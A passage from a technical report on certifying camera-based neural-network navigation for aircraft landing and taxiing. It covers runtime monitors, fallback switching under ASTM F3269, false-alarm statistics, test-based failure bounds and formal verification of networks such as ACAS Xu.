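Calling a feature "content" means only that it is common to four image sources. The team notes that if all four mostly show clear skies, a direction that responds to clear sky counts as content. The horizon is a similar case, because it is not visible on every approach.

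The named features are also a small sample. The published pictures show only eight of the 512 directions, four for content and four for style, which Valentin and colleagues say they selected slightly. Switching off one direction at a time and measuring how far the corners move would give stronger evidence, but they leave this to future work.

### What an AUROC of 0.96 means

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of bad inputs detected against the share of sound inputs rejected as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

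An aircraft uses one threshold, and the AUROC does not determine what happens there. Three imaginary detectors, all with an AUROC of 0.96, illustrate how much can differ:

| Sound images rejected | Bad images missed if both sets of scores follow equally wide bell curves | Bad images missed if 4% of them look perfectly sound | Bad images missed if 4% of sound images look worse than any bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
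| 5% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 1% | 44% | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 4% | 100% |

Earlier in this report, two independent monitors that each missed one hazardous error in 100 barely met an integrity limit of 10⁻⁷. None of the three detectors achieves that miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent or lower.

Other recent results show the same gap. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) reports an AUROC of nearly 0.99 for most of its vessels when sensor noise is strong. For one vessel with the mildest noise, a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the noisy inputs also rejects about 13 per cent of the normal ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors in systems that learn by trial and error, therefore reports both the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection. The two measures favoured the same detector for all but one of nine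 types of anomaly.

Engineers can guarantee a false-alarm rate more easily than a detection rate. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for a robot's failure detector, which limits false alarms on successful runs under familiar conditions. For unfamiliar conditions, the study measures the detector's performance but cannot guarantee it. Guaranteeing a limit on missed detections would require a representative sample of future failures, which nobody has.

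### An easy class to reject

The Stanford detector also had an easy task. For the bad images, the team chose crops that left all four runway corners outside the frame and typically showed fields, sky or buildings. The network cannot locate corners in such images, and many simpler checks might detect them. The study does not compare the detector with any other method, so it is unclear whether the 34 directions work better than the network's own uncertainty estimate or an ensemble.

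Harder cases would include one corner hidden by trees, glare over the threshold, a taxiway, and a parallel runway. A taxiway has tarmac edges and painted lines, so it may activate many of the content directions, and a parallel runway should activate all of them. The detector records which features are present but not where they are, and its input omits the coloured block that marks which runway the network should use. It therefore has no evident way to detect that the network has used the wrong runway.

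About seven of the 34 directions represent style. An active direction can only make acceptance more likely, so the detector accepts images partly because they resemble a particular simulator or map service. Images from a real camera may not activate those directions, in which case the detector would reject more good images than it did in the test.

### Using partial insight

Even so, a list of features is useful during development. If a direction that responds to the horizon contributes strongly to the output, the engineer can collect images of approaches in mountain valleys, or erase the horizon from test images and see whether the predicted corners move. If the output stage relies on a texture found in only one simulator, the engineer can add images without it and retrain. Ordinary test scores will not expose either dependence until the tests include an image without the feature. These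 experiments can confirm a particular weakness but cannot rule out others.

During operation, unlike a distance score or an ensemble, the monitor can report which expected feature was absent. Repeated rejections at one airport for missing threshold markings would suggest worn paint, which maintenance staff could check. The monitor can do this only for directions whose meaning someone has tested.

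For the integrity calculation, the assessor needs to know what share of hazardous errors the monitor catches in images that passed the image-statistics and corner-misfit checks, at a false-alarm rate the operation can tolerate. To support a claim that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 such errors, it must catch about 300 independent ones without a miss. Until then, it can run silently on flights that use other guidance. Each recorded disagreement between the camera and that guidance would show whether the monitor would have rejected the image. These recordings would also provide the hard examples that the Stanford test set lacks.

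## Switching to a fallback in time

Rejecting a wrong position protects the aircraft only if something else can guide it safely from then on. The engineer has to choose that fallback and work out how late the aircraft can switch to it.

The usual pattern is the Simplex architecture, also known as runtime assurance. A high-performance component, here the network, runs in normal conditions. A monitor checks it, and a switch transfers control to a simpler fallback when a check fails. *Certified Control* (2021) describes an arrangement of this kind in the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design while a more complex controller flies it. For learned components, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting what the component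 may control, without trying to verify all of its behaviour.

### The trusted parts around the network

Aviation has a standard for this pattern, ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The current edition (2021) replaced the first, from 2017. ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind and expects that it may also suit some aspects of crewed ones, so an applicant seeking approval for an airliner cannot assume that an authority will accept it.

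In the standard's terms, the network is a complex function and the fallback is a recovery function. An input manager checks incoming data before the monitor, switch or fallback uses it. The central rule, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, is that these trusted parts need the design assurance level that the network's task demands. For the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues put at level A, the monitor, switch and fallback would all need level A, but the network would not.

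This rule excludes many monitors proposed for neural networks. An ensemble or a detector trained on the network's activations is itself learned, and its designers cannot trace its outputs to requirements either. Such a monitor can raise additional alarms, but the trusted monitor has to be something like the corner-misfit test or a comparison with another sensor.

ASTM also intends the pattern to let engineers upgrade the network after the first approval with little change to the certification. This benefit is limited for a navigation system because a retrained network may fail more often, or in ways that the monitor catches less often, and both rates enter the integrity calculation.

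Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, notes that it may be impossible to build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. This problem is worse in navigation than in flight control. A monitor for a flight controller can compare the aircraft's measured position and speed with fixed limits. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, point out that existing safety filters assume perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state, or an estimate of known accuracy. In navigation, the network supplies part of that estimate, so the monitor needs position information from another source.

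### How late the switch can be

*Certified Control* distinguishes the safe region, which contains every acceptable state of the vehicle, from a smaller recovery region, where the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe. An aircraft rolling towards the edge of a runway is in the safe region while its wheels are on the asphalt, but it leaves the recovery region earlier, once braking can no longer stop it before the edge.

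Suppose the fallback is to brake in a straight line. The latest switching point, measured sideways from the centre line, is

s = D − e − (vt + v²/2a) sin θ,

where D is the distance from the centre line to the edge, e the largest position error, v the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration, and θ the largest possible angle between the aircraft's heading and the centre line. Sinha and colleagues simulated a taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and treated errors of up to 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading as tolerable. With a computed heading of 10 degrees, θ is 17 degrees. A delay of one second and a deceleration of 2 m/s² then give these limits:

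| Speed | Distance to stop, including the delay | Sideways movement | Latest switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 4.1 m | 1.2 m | 3.5 m from the centre line |
| 5 m/s | 11.3 m | 3.3 m | 1.4 m from the centre line |
| 10 m/s | 35 m | 10.2 m | None |

At 10 m/s, even an aircraft on the centre line could leave the runway before it stopped. No monitor can fix this, so the aircraft has to taxi more slowly.

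For a landing, the same calculation uses height. Suppose the computed height is 60 m, but the aircraft is really at 50 m and sinking at 3.7 m per second. The crew cannot see the ground, so they do not start to climb until they get an alarm. The aircraft loses 22 m during the six-second time to alert, 7 m while the crew take two seconds to react, and another 7 m while an upward acceleration of 1 m/s² stops the descent. That leaves 14 m, so four more seconds of delay would put the aircraft on the ground.

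These formulas suit simple manoeuvres. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), an onboard computer calculates every state the vehicle could reach within a short time. This method handles turns and changing speeds better than a fixed limit does.

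Sinha and colleagues go further and change how the vehicle moves in normal operation. At every step, their software plans the intended route together with a fallback route that ends in a recovery set, a group of states where the vehicle can remain safe without its camera. Both plans must start with the same action, so that if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the vehicle can follow the fallback route it has already calculated.

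In a simulation of a drone crossing a busy road, the fallback is to land. The software keeps the drone within reach of the near side until it finds a way to cross and still land on the far side. A simpler controller that looks for a landing place only after the camera fails comes down on the road. The equivalent for an aircraft approaching a runway is to check, before descending, that it could climb without the camera and clear the terrain.

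The calculated limit and the planned route assume that the fallback works. If engineers cannot verify the fallback in advance, the system can check the fallback's commands during operation. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that such checks can replace advance verification, and show neural networks preventing collisions among simulated F-16s despite occasional unsafe commands. Their method still requires the aircraft's positions.

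### Choosing a fallback that will be there

A fallback may be unavailable for the same reason that the system needs it:

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is unavailable or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the image and coast on inertial sensors | An accurate position and velocity just before the fault | After perhaps half a minute, or if the position was already wrong |
| Return to satellite navigation | Genuine signals | During jamming or spoofing |
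| Use an instrument landing system | A transmitter at the runway | At many smaller airfields |
| Go around | Height, thrust and a safe climb path | Very late in the landing, or among mountains without reliable guidance |
| Hand over to the pilot | A view of the runway or trustworthy instruments, and time | In fog close to the ground, or with no pilot on board |
| Stop a road vehicle | Working brakes and a safe place to stop | In fast traffic or on a level crossing |
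| Stop a train | Enough clear track | When the next danger is closer than the braking distance |

Switching to a fallback is most awkward under jamming. The ENAC design, which runs two navigation solutions in parallel, switches to the camera when jamming blocks the satellite signals, so satellite navigation cannot be the fallback if the monitor then rejects the camera. At an airfield without ground aids, the aircraft can coast for a short time and then has to go around.

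A go-around is a good default for an airliner because a climb needs attitude, airspeed and thrust, but no accurate position. At an airport in a valley, however, the climb may include a turn, and the crew need to know where to start it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a rule requiring, for every condition in which the network may operate, a monitor that can detect the network's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the engineer must add it or forbid the operation. During jamming, that could mean forbidding camera approaches to the valley airport unless the inertial unit or a ground beacon can guide the climb.

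ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function. An alarm helps a pilot by turning misleading guidance into lost guidance, which Thys and colleagues expect crews to handle far better. But they expect this largely because pilots can finish the landing by eye, which they cannot do in thick fog.

Stopping is a simpler fallback for vehicles on the ground, but a train travelling at 160 km/h with a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² needs 1.4 km to stop. Stopping also doesn't establish which of two parallel tracks the train is on, so the controllers need another way to locate it before it moves again. A car that stops in a motorway lane avoids using a wrong position but may be hit from behind.

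The fallback also has to be ready to take over immediately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a backup controller that continuously computes a safe response while the primary controller is in control. For navigation, this means keeping the inertial solution running and the ground receiver tuned throughout the approach.

### What repeated checks cost

A monitor that raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000 sounds reliable. If it checks 150 independent images during an approach, the probability of at least one false alarm is

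1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 0.14,

so going around at every alarm would interrupt about one approach in seven. The Category I continuity figure permits about one in 12,500, or 0.008 per cent.

An obvious remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. With one image per second, the effect depends on whether false alarms come singly or in runs. The last column assumes that each false alarm has a 70 per cent chance of continuing in the next image. It then lasts 3.3 seconds on average, similar to the three seconds for which Daedalean's errors stayed correlated:

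| Alarms required in a row | Time after the first alarm | Approaches interrupted, independent images | Approaches interrupted, correlated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 14% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1 s | 0.015% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 s | 0.000015% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 5 s | Practically none | 0.7% |
| 19 | 18 s | Practically none | 0.007% |

Three alarms in a row would be enough if the images were independent, but because they are correlated it takes 19. The last comes 18 seconds after the first, which is three times the permitted time to alert. A faster camera would not help much, because most of the extra images would show the same shadow.

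Waiting for several alarms also makes real faults easier to miss. If the monitor has a 90 per cent chance of catching a persistent fault in each image, independently of the others, a rule that needs three alarms in a row has about a 5 per cent chance of failing to act within six images, compared with one in a million for a rule that acts on the first alarm.

A better solution is to use different fallbacks for short and long interruptions. At the first alarm, the system drops the image and coasts on inertial data while the approach continues. The protection level grows during coasting, and the crew go around only if that level exceeds the alert limit. Over 18 seconds, an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error of 1.6 m, and an initial velocity error of 0.1 m/s adds 1.8 m. Under the assumptions in the table, an inertial unit of this quality could therefore bridge almost all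 the false alarms.

The system also needs a rule for when to start using the camera again. If it accepted the first image that passed the check, a monitor that misses one faulty image in ten would soon let one through. Nagarajan and colleagues also warn about chattering, which is rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback. Requiring several accepted images in a row before using the camera again reduces both problems, but the system has to coast for longer.

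### When the filter has already absorbed the error

Coasting works only if the position was right when coasting began. If an error grows slowly, the Kalman filter may follow it without producing a difference between its predictions and the measurements large enough to trigger an alarm.

The height filter from the earlier example shows how. Its prediction has a variance of 4 m² and the camera's measurement a variance of 12 m², so the gain is 0.25. If the filter adds 1 m² of uncertainty each second, these values repeat at every update. Now let the camera's height error grow by 0.2 m per second. At each update the filter corrects a quarter of the gap between camera and prediction, and the gap then widens by another 0.2 m. It stops growing when the two changes balance:

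gap = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 m.

Noise alone gives the gap a standard deviation of √(4 + 12) = 4 m, so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ requires a threshold of 17.7 m. A sudden error of 30 m would almost always exceed it. The slow error never brings the gap close to the threshold. Yet after 53 seconds the filter's height is wrong by 10 m, which equals the alert limit, and its stated standard deviation is still 1.7 m.

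Averaging the gaps over a minute reduces their noise to about 0.5 m. The average gap of 0.8 m is then only one and a half standard deviations from zero, which is too small for a reliable alarm. A radio altimeter could reveal the 10 m error, but if the system then stopped using the camera, the error would remain in the filter and coasting would preserve it.

The fallback therefore has to start from a position that the camera has not corrupted. A second inertial solution that the camera never corrects provides one for a short time. The system can also return to a saved copy of the main filter's state, but the engineer has to know how long an error could grow before an alarm. If neither is available, the crew should go around as soon as the altimeter and the camera disagree.

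### Experiments on camera-guided taxiing

Several teams have tested runtime assurance on taxiing, where stopping is a natural fallback. Boeing's TaxiNet is a neural network that uses a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. Conventional software turns these estimates into steering commands. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre line.

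Cofer, of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, presents a safety system for a network with this task. The system ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, a US defence research programme that helped to fund the work. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centre line without the network. The preferred monitor adds up the velocities that GPS measures. The second finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. The third adds up inertial accelerations when neither of the others works.

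A contingency manager uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then orders it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft avoids unnecessary stops on an active runway. A separate monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the system uses the result to resume normal taxiing. The team generated the contingency manager and the software that chooses between monitors from formal specifications, with proofs that both are correct.

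To provoke failures, the team trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and then had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no rates of missed detection or false alarm, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together on an obvious failure, but not how often they would catch a subtle one.

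The three monitors are also less independent than they look. The image-processing monitor resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the other two estimates is better. If the image processing mistook another painted line for the centre line, the error could spread to all three.

Sinha and colleagues measured the rates in a simulator. They trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then let the weather worsen during some runs. A second network, trained to reproduce the same images, served as the monitor. Its error in reproducing a new image measured how unusual that image was. When the error crossed a threshold, the aircraft braked to a stop using only its measured speed.

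The team set the threshold with 100 practice runs and tested it on 900 others. Images within a run are correlated, so the team took only one measurement from each practice run, the score when the network's error first exceeded the tolerable size. Because the runs are independent of one another, conformal prediction can limit the miss rate. With the limit set at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 per cent of those that stopped would have left it without the intervention. Even at a limit of 5 per cent, false alarms were close to zero.

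These results are encouraging for so few practice runs, but with at most 100 practice failures, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 1 per cent. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 10,000 would require about 10,000 recorded failures, from the same mixture of weather that the aircraft will meet in service. The monitor is also a neural network, which conflicts with the F3269 rule on trusted parts.

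Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, object to monitors that react to every large error, because a large error may be harmless when the aircraft is in the middle of the runway, while a smaller one near the edge may be disastrous. They simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s in the morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies. For each combination, they estimated the starting positions and headings from which the network would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway. They then trained a detector on the images seen from those states and used it to trigger a fallback. The detector outperformed alternatives based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty.

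Such a detector recognises situations that the network cannot handle, but the system also has to switch while the fallback can still work. Some of those starting states may be so close to the edge that braking is already too late. An engineer who adopts the method should therefore also calculate the recovery region for the brakes and make sure that the alarm comes before the aircraft leaves it.

In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025), Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues flew a drone with a safety layer that blocks dangerous manoeuvres chosen with the help of a neural network. The drone completed all 15 flights in moderate and dense forest and 12 of 15 in very dense undergrowth, where an earlier system had completed five of 15 comparable flights. The team improved the depth images, the steering and the position estimate at the same time,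 so the safety layer's contribution is unclear from these totals. To judge a switch to a fallback, an assessor needs a record of each intervention, including the true position when the fault began, when the alarm came and when the fallback had the vehicle under control.

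## Testing and formal verification before use

The integrity calculation depends on failure rates, which the engineer has to establish before the system guides an aircraft. Testing estimates a rate from a sample of cases. Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a set. So far, formal verification works only for small networks with few inputs, or for very simple images.

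### What a test without failures proves

If a system fails with probability p on each approach, the chance that it completes n independent approaches without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np).

If the probability p of failure per trial is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about 5 per cent. A test of n trials without failures therefore supports an upper bound of 3/n on p with 95 per cent confidence.

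Testing on 1,261 independent images, the size of Valentin and colleagues' 2025 validation set, would only support a failure rate below 2.4×10⁻³ per image, even if no failures occurred. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ per approach would take 30 million independent approaches without a failure, equal to 82 years of traffic at an airport with a thousand landings a day.

A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. An engineer who planned for 30 million approaches and sees one failure would need 47 million to support the same claim. Retraining the network to remove the fault restarts the count from zero.

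The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 30,000 approaches are flown without a failure and 1 per cent of them are in low sun, the upper bound on the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per approach for the whole mix but 10⁻² for approaches in low sun.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can supply the number of test approaches needed. Thirty million approaches of 150 seconds each would take 143 years to run one after another in real time, but about five days on a thousand computers, each running at ten times real time.

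The simulation should include the aircraft's response. *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (Jia, 2023) describes a simulated aircraft that navigates by a neural network's pose estimates. An error in the estimate from one image then changes the flight path and therefore the next image. A test on a fixed set of images leaves out this feedback.

Most landing approaches simulated at random cause no trouble. Adaptive failure search, or falsification, uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. The engineer defines a score, such as the smallest margin between the position error and the alert limit during an approach. An optimisation program then varies the sun angle, haze and starting position to reduce the margin. If moving the sun from 30 to 20 degrees off the nose cuts the margin from 6 m to 4 m, the program might try 10 degrees next. *Falsification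 of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) applies this method to camera-guided landing.

A search for failures produces examples but no failure rate. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because a network's output may jump from the runway to a taxiway without any gradual loss of margin for the search to follow.

Importance sampling does estimate a rate. The engineer draws conditions from a distribution q in which difficult cases are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

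estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here f is the distribution of conditions in real operation, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose real glare, measured on some scale, follows the standard bell curve, and a network fails whenever the glare exceeds 5.2. Its failure probability is then 10⁻⁷. If the engineer instead draws the glare from a bell curve centred on 5.2, about half the runs fail, each with a very small weight. A thousand such runs are enough to estimate the probability to within about 15 per cent, whereas ordinary random sampling would need more than a billion.

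The estimate is accurate only if f is accurate. If the spread of real glare is 20 per cent wider than assumed, the true failure probability is more than 70 times the estimate. Accuracy also depends on the choice of q. If the network fails when the glare is below −5.2 as well, runs drawn from q will almost never reach those conditions. The estimate will then be half the true value, and the error will not be visible in the results.

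Errors in the simulator also affect both methods. A search may find failures caused by rendering errors that no real camera would record, and neither method can find failures caused by spray or dirty glass if the simulator never draws them. The engineer should therefore look for each simulated failure in flight recordings or try to reproduce it with a real camera. Importance sampling is easier to defend for the pose solver, misfit check and Kalman filter than for the network, because the engineer can test this conventional software with errors drawn from a measured distribution instead of with simulated images.

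### How formal verification bounds a network

A very small network illustrates the method. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two internal units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₂ − h₁.

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6. Testing a thousand values of x would support this but leave the values between them unchecked. A simple verification method calculates the range of each unit. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it does not account for both units depending on the same x.

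Splitting the input range solves the problem. For x up to 0.5, h₁ is zero and y = x. For x above 0.5, both units are active and y = 1 − x. In both halves y lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves the requirement for every possible x.

An exact method has to cover every combination of active and inactive units that can occur. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so verification programs use loose bounds to rule out as many as they can, and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. They produce a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

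A common requirement for image networks is that small changes to the pixels of one image must not change the output much. An engineer might prove that changing every pixel by up to one grey level moves no predicted runway corner by more than two pixels. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person. It does not cover haze, which changes the pixels far more, or the view from 10 m further on.

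### An unsafe collision-avoidance prototype

The most thoroughly studied aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each encounter and stored it in a very large table. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks, which took up about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 units, and its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network the system uses. The advice is to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing.

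*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers only one piece of advice, and the system issues new advice every second, so the proof does not show that the aircraft will miss each other.

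In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network, so one run gives the advice for a whole grid cell. They started from all the near-collisions, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision. If no states remain, that near-collision cannot happen. If the chain reaches back to where the system first becomes active, with the aircraft about 60,000 feet apart, the system has failed to prevent it.

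The analysis favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. It still usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks, without the rounding, failed in the same encounters. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster one behind it when the networks turned it back into the other's path.

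In another case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft wrapped round from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the failure. Christensen and colleagues suggest using the sine and cosine of such angles as inputs, because neither jumps when the angle wraps round.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. These speeds are faster than an airliner cruises and make up less than a fifth of the range for which the designers trained the networks. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a near-collision.

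The proof also covers the distance only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the whole 1,000-foot danger zone within one interval. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

Random simulation, by contrast, produced only about seven near-collisions in 150 million runs of encounters in which the aircraft start at different heights, a rate of roughly 5×10⁻⁸. The aircraft's own speed was at most 343 feet per second in every near-collision, so the runs did not reveal the failure at 964 feet per second. The rate applies to encounters drawn evenly from the whole range of angles and speeds. An aircraft whose route often produces the dangerous geometry would face a much higher rate, so these encounters can matter even though they were rare in simulation.

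### Verifying control from camera images

The same analysis is much harder when the system uses a camera, because it requires a mathematical description of how the image depends on the aircraft's position. To get one, researchers have either trained a network to generate the images or calculated them from geometry.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) takes the first approach for aircraft taxiing, the task of Boeing's TaxiNet. The image has 128 pixels, too many inputs for existing closed-loop methods, so the researchers trained a generative network to produce the image from four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers for other variation between images. They joined this network to the steering network to form a single network with four inputs. They could then bound its output over small ranges of position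 and heading, and they used these bounds to verify the controller's closed-loop performance.

This required severe simplifications. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16 and replaced their original image generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

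An image only 16 columns wide may be enough for following a painted line, but it is too coarse for finding runway corners. If the landing camera's 3,000 by 2,000 pixel image were reduced to 16 columns, each would cover 188 of the original pixels, while the runway is only 30 pixels wide at 3 km. The proof also covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to skid marks or a shadow across the centre line if the generator never draws them.

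Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) apply the geometric approach to landing in *NNLander-VeriF*. They object that researchers have only tested simplified models of perception on samples, without proving that the models match the camera. Their own model is an ideal camera that shows the two runway edges as lines in an image whose pixels are either 0 or 1. They describe the aircraft by its pitch, height, sideways position and distance along the runway.

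Santa Cruz and Shoukry represent the camera as a neural network with weights set by hand. A network made of weighted sums and maxima cannot exactly reproduce the division by distance in a perspective view, so they avoid the division by describing the aircraft's position through where the ends of the runway edges appear in the image. They then join the camera network to the control network and divide the possible positions into small regions. For each region, they calculate which control actions are safe and use a verification program to check that the joined network outputs only those actions. They applied the method to one control network, trained by imitation.

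The result does not depend on a learned image generator, but the scene contains no taxiway, parallel runway, haze or shadow, and the aircraft cannot roll or turn. The two example requirements are that the aircraft eventually reaches the ground with zero pitch and that it never passes the end of a 3,000 m runway. These are weak, because an aircraft that touched down short of the runway would satisfy both.

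### A pose estimator with a calculated error bound

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use the same kind of camera model to bound a network's pose error. The target is a flat object of known shape, and the image is again made of zeros and ones. They generate images to train the network, then test it on a regular grid of poses.

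The bound for poses between the grid points comes from Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If L_c is the constant for the camera model, L_n the constant for the network, η the grid spacing and ε the largest error on the grid, then

pose error ≤ (δ + η)(L_c L_n + 1) + ε.

Any pose is at most η from a tested one, so the images from the two poses differ by at most L_c η and the network's outputs by at most L_c L_n η. The extra η accounts for the difference between the poses themselves. The remaining quantity, δ, is the largest distance between two poses that produce identical images.

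The team tested a model of runway markings measuring 30 by 10 cm, seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, on a grid of 5.8 million poses. The spacing was 50 mm in position and 5 degrees in angle. The largest position error was 1,963 mm and L_n was about 0.4. With L_c = 1 and δ = 0, the bound is

50 × (0.4 + 1) + 1,963 ≈ 2,033 mm.

The angle bound is 31 degrees. These bounds are too large to be useful. If the errors are straight-line distances, a program that ignored the image and always returned the middle of the allowed region would be wrong by at most 1,640 mm and 20 degrees. The method did better on a road sign, with bounds of 434 mm and 22 degrees, compared with about 820 mm and 45 degrees for always returning the middle.

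The assumptions behind the bound are also doubtful. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid produced the same image, but this does not rule out matches between grid points. They state L_c = 1 without deriving it. In their units, this means that moving the camera by less than 1 mm can never change a pixel. At 1.2 m, 1 mm covers almost half a pixel with their camera, so such a movement would change many pixels along the edges of the markings. No finite constant can be strictly correct, because an arbitrarily small movement can switch a pixel from 0 to 1.

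The network's median error was 128 mm, much smaller than the bound. The best conventional geometric method in the comparison had a median error of 23 mm but returned a usable pose for only 89 per cent of the images, while the network returned one for every image. For a landing system with a fallback, a missing pose is usually less dangerous than a wrong one, so the conventional solver remains the better choice.

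### Safety Nets

If a network has few enough possible inputs, an engineer can run it on all of them before use. A Safety Net does this and stores the correct answer in a table for each input the network gets wrong. During operation, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The system gives correct results even with a poor network, but then it needs a larger table.

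Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu:

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

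A conventional table for such a system needs at least 4 GiB, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. The team trained and tested each network on the same complete set of points. This is acceptable here because the network never receives an input outside that set, but it would be a serious mistake for a runway network, which does receive new inputs.

The system is guaranteed to agree with the original table at the grid points, but this does not show that the table prevents collisions. During operation, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point. The grid's angles are 9 degrees apart, and its largest distances are 8,000 feet apart, so rounding can change the distance by up to 4,000 feet. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, used formal verification to compare the network with the table over whole boxes of inputs, including the points between grid points.

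The number of points to check grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With 40 values per input and 20 microseconds per run, roughly the time HCAS takes, checking a network with five inputs takes about half an hour. With eight inputs it takes four years, and with ten it takes more than 6,000 years.

Memory may run out sooner. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points per network. If each of 40 networks were still wrong on 0.35 per cent of its points, and each correction took 21 bytes, the corrections would take up about 3.5 GB of memory.

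Camera images are far beyond this range. Even an image of 8 by 16 black-or-white pixels has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, which would take about 10²² years to check at a billion per second. The runway network's input has more than 150,000 numbers. There is also no table of correct answers for all possible images, and rounding an image to the "nearest" stored one makes little sense, because two pictures from the same position can differ more in their pixels than two from different positions.

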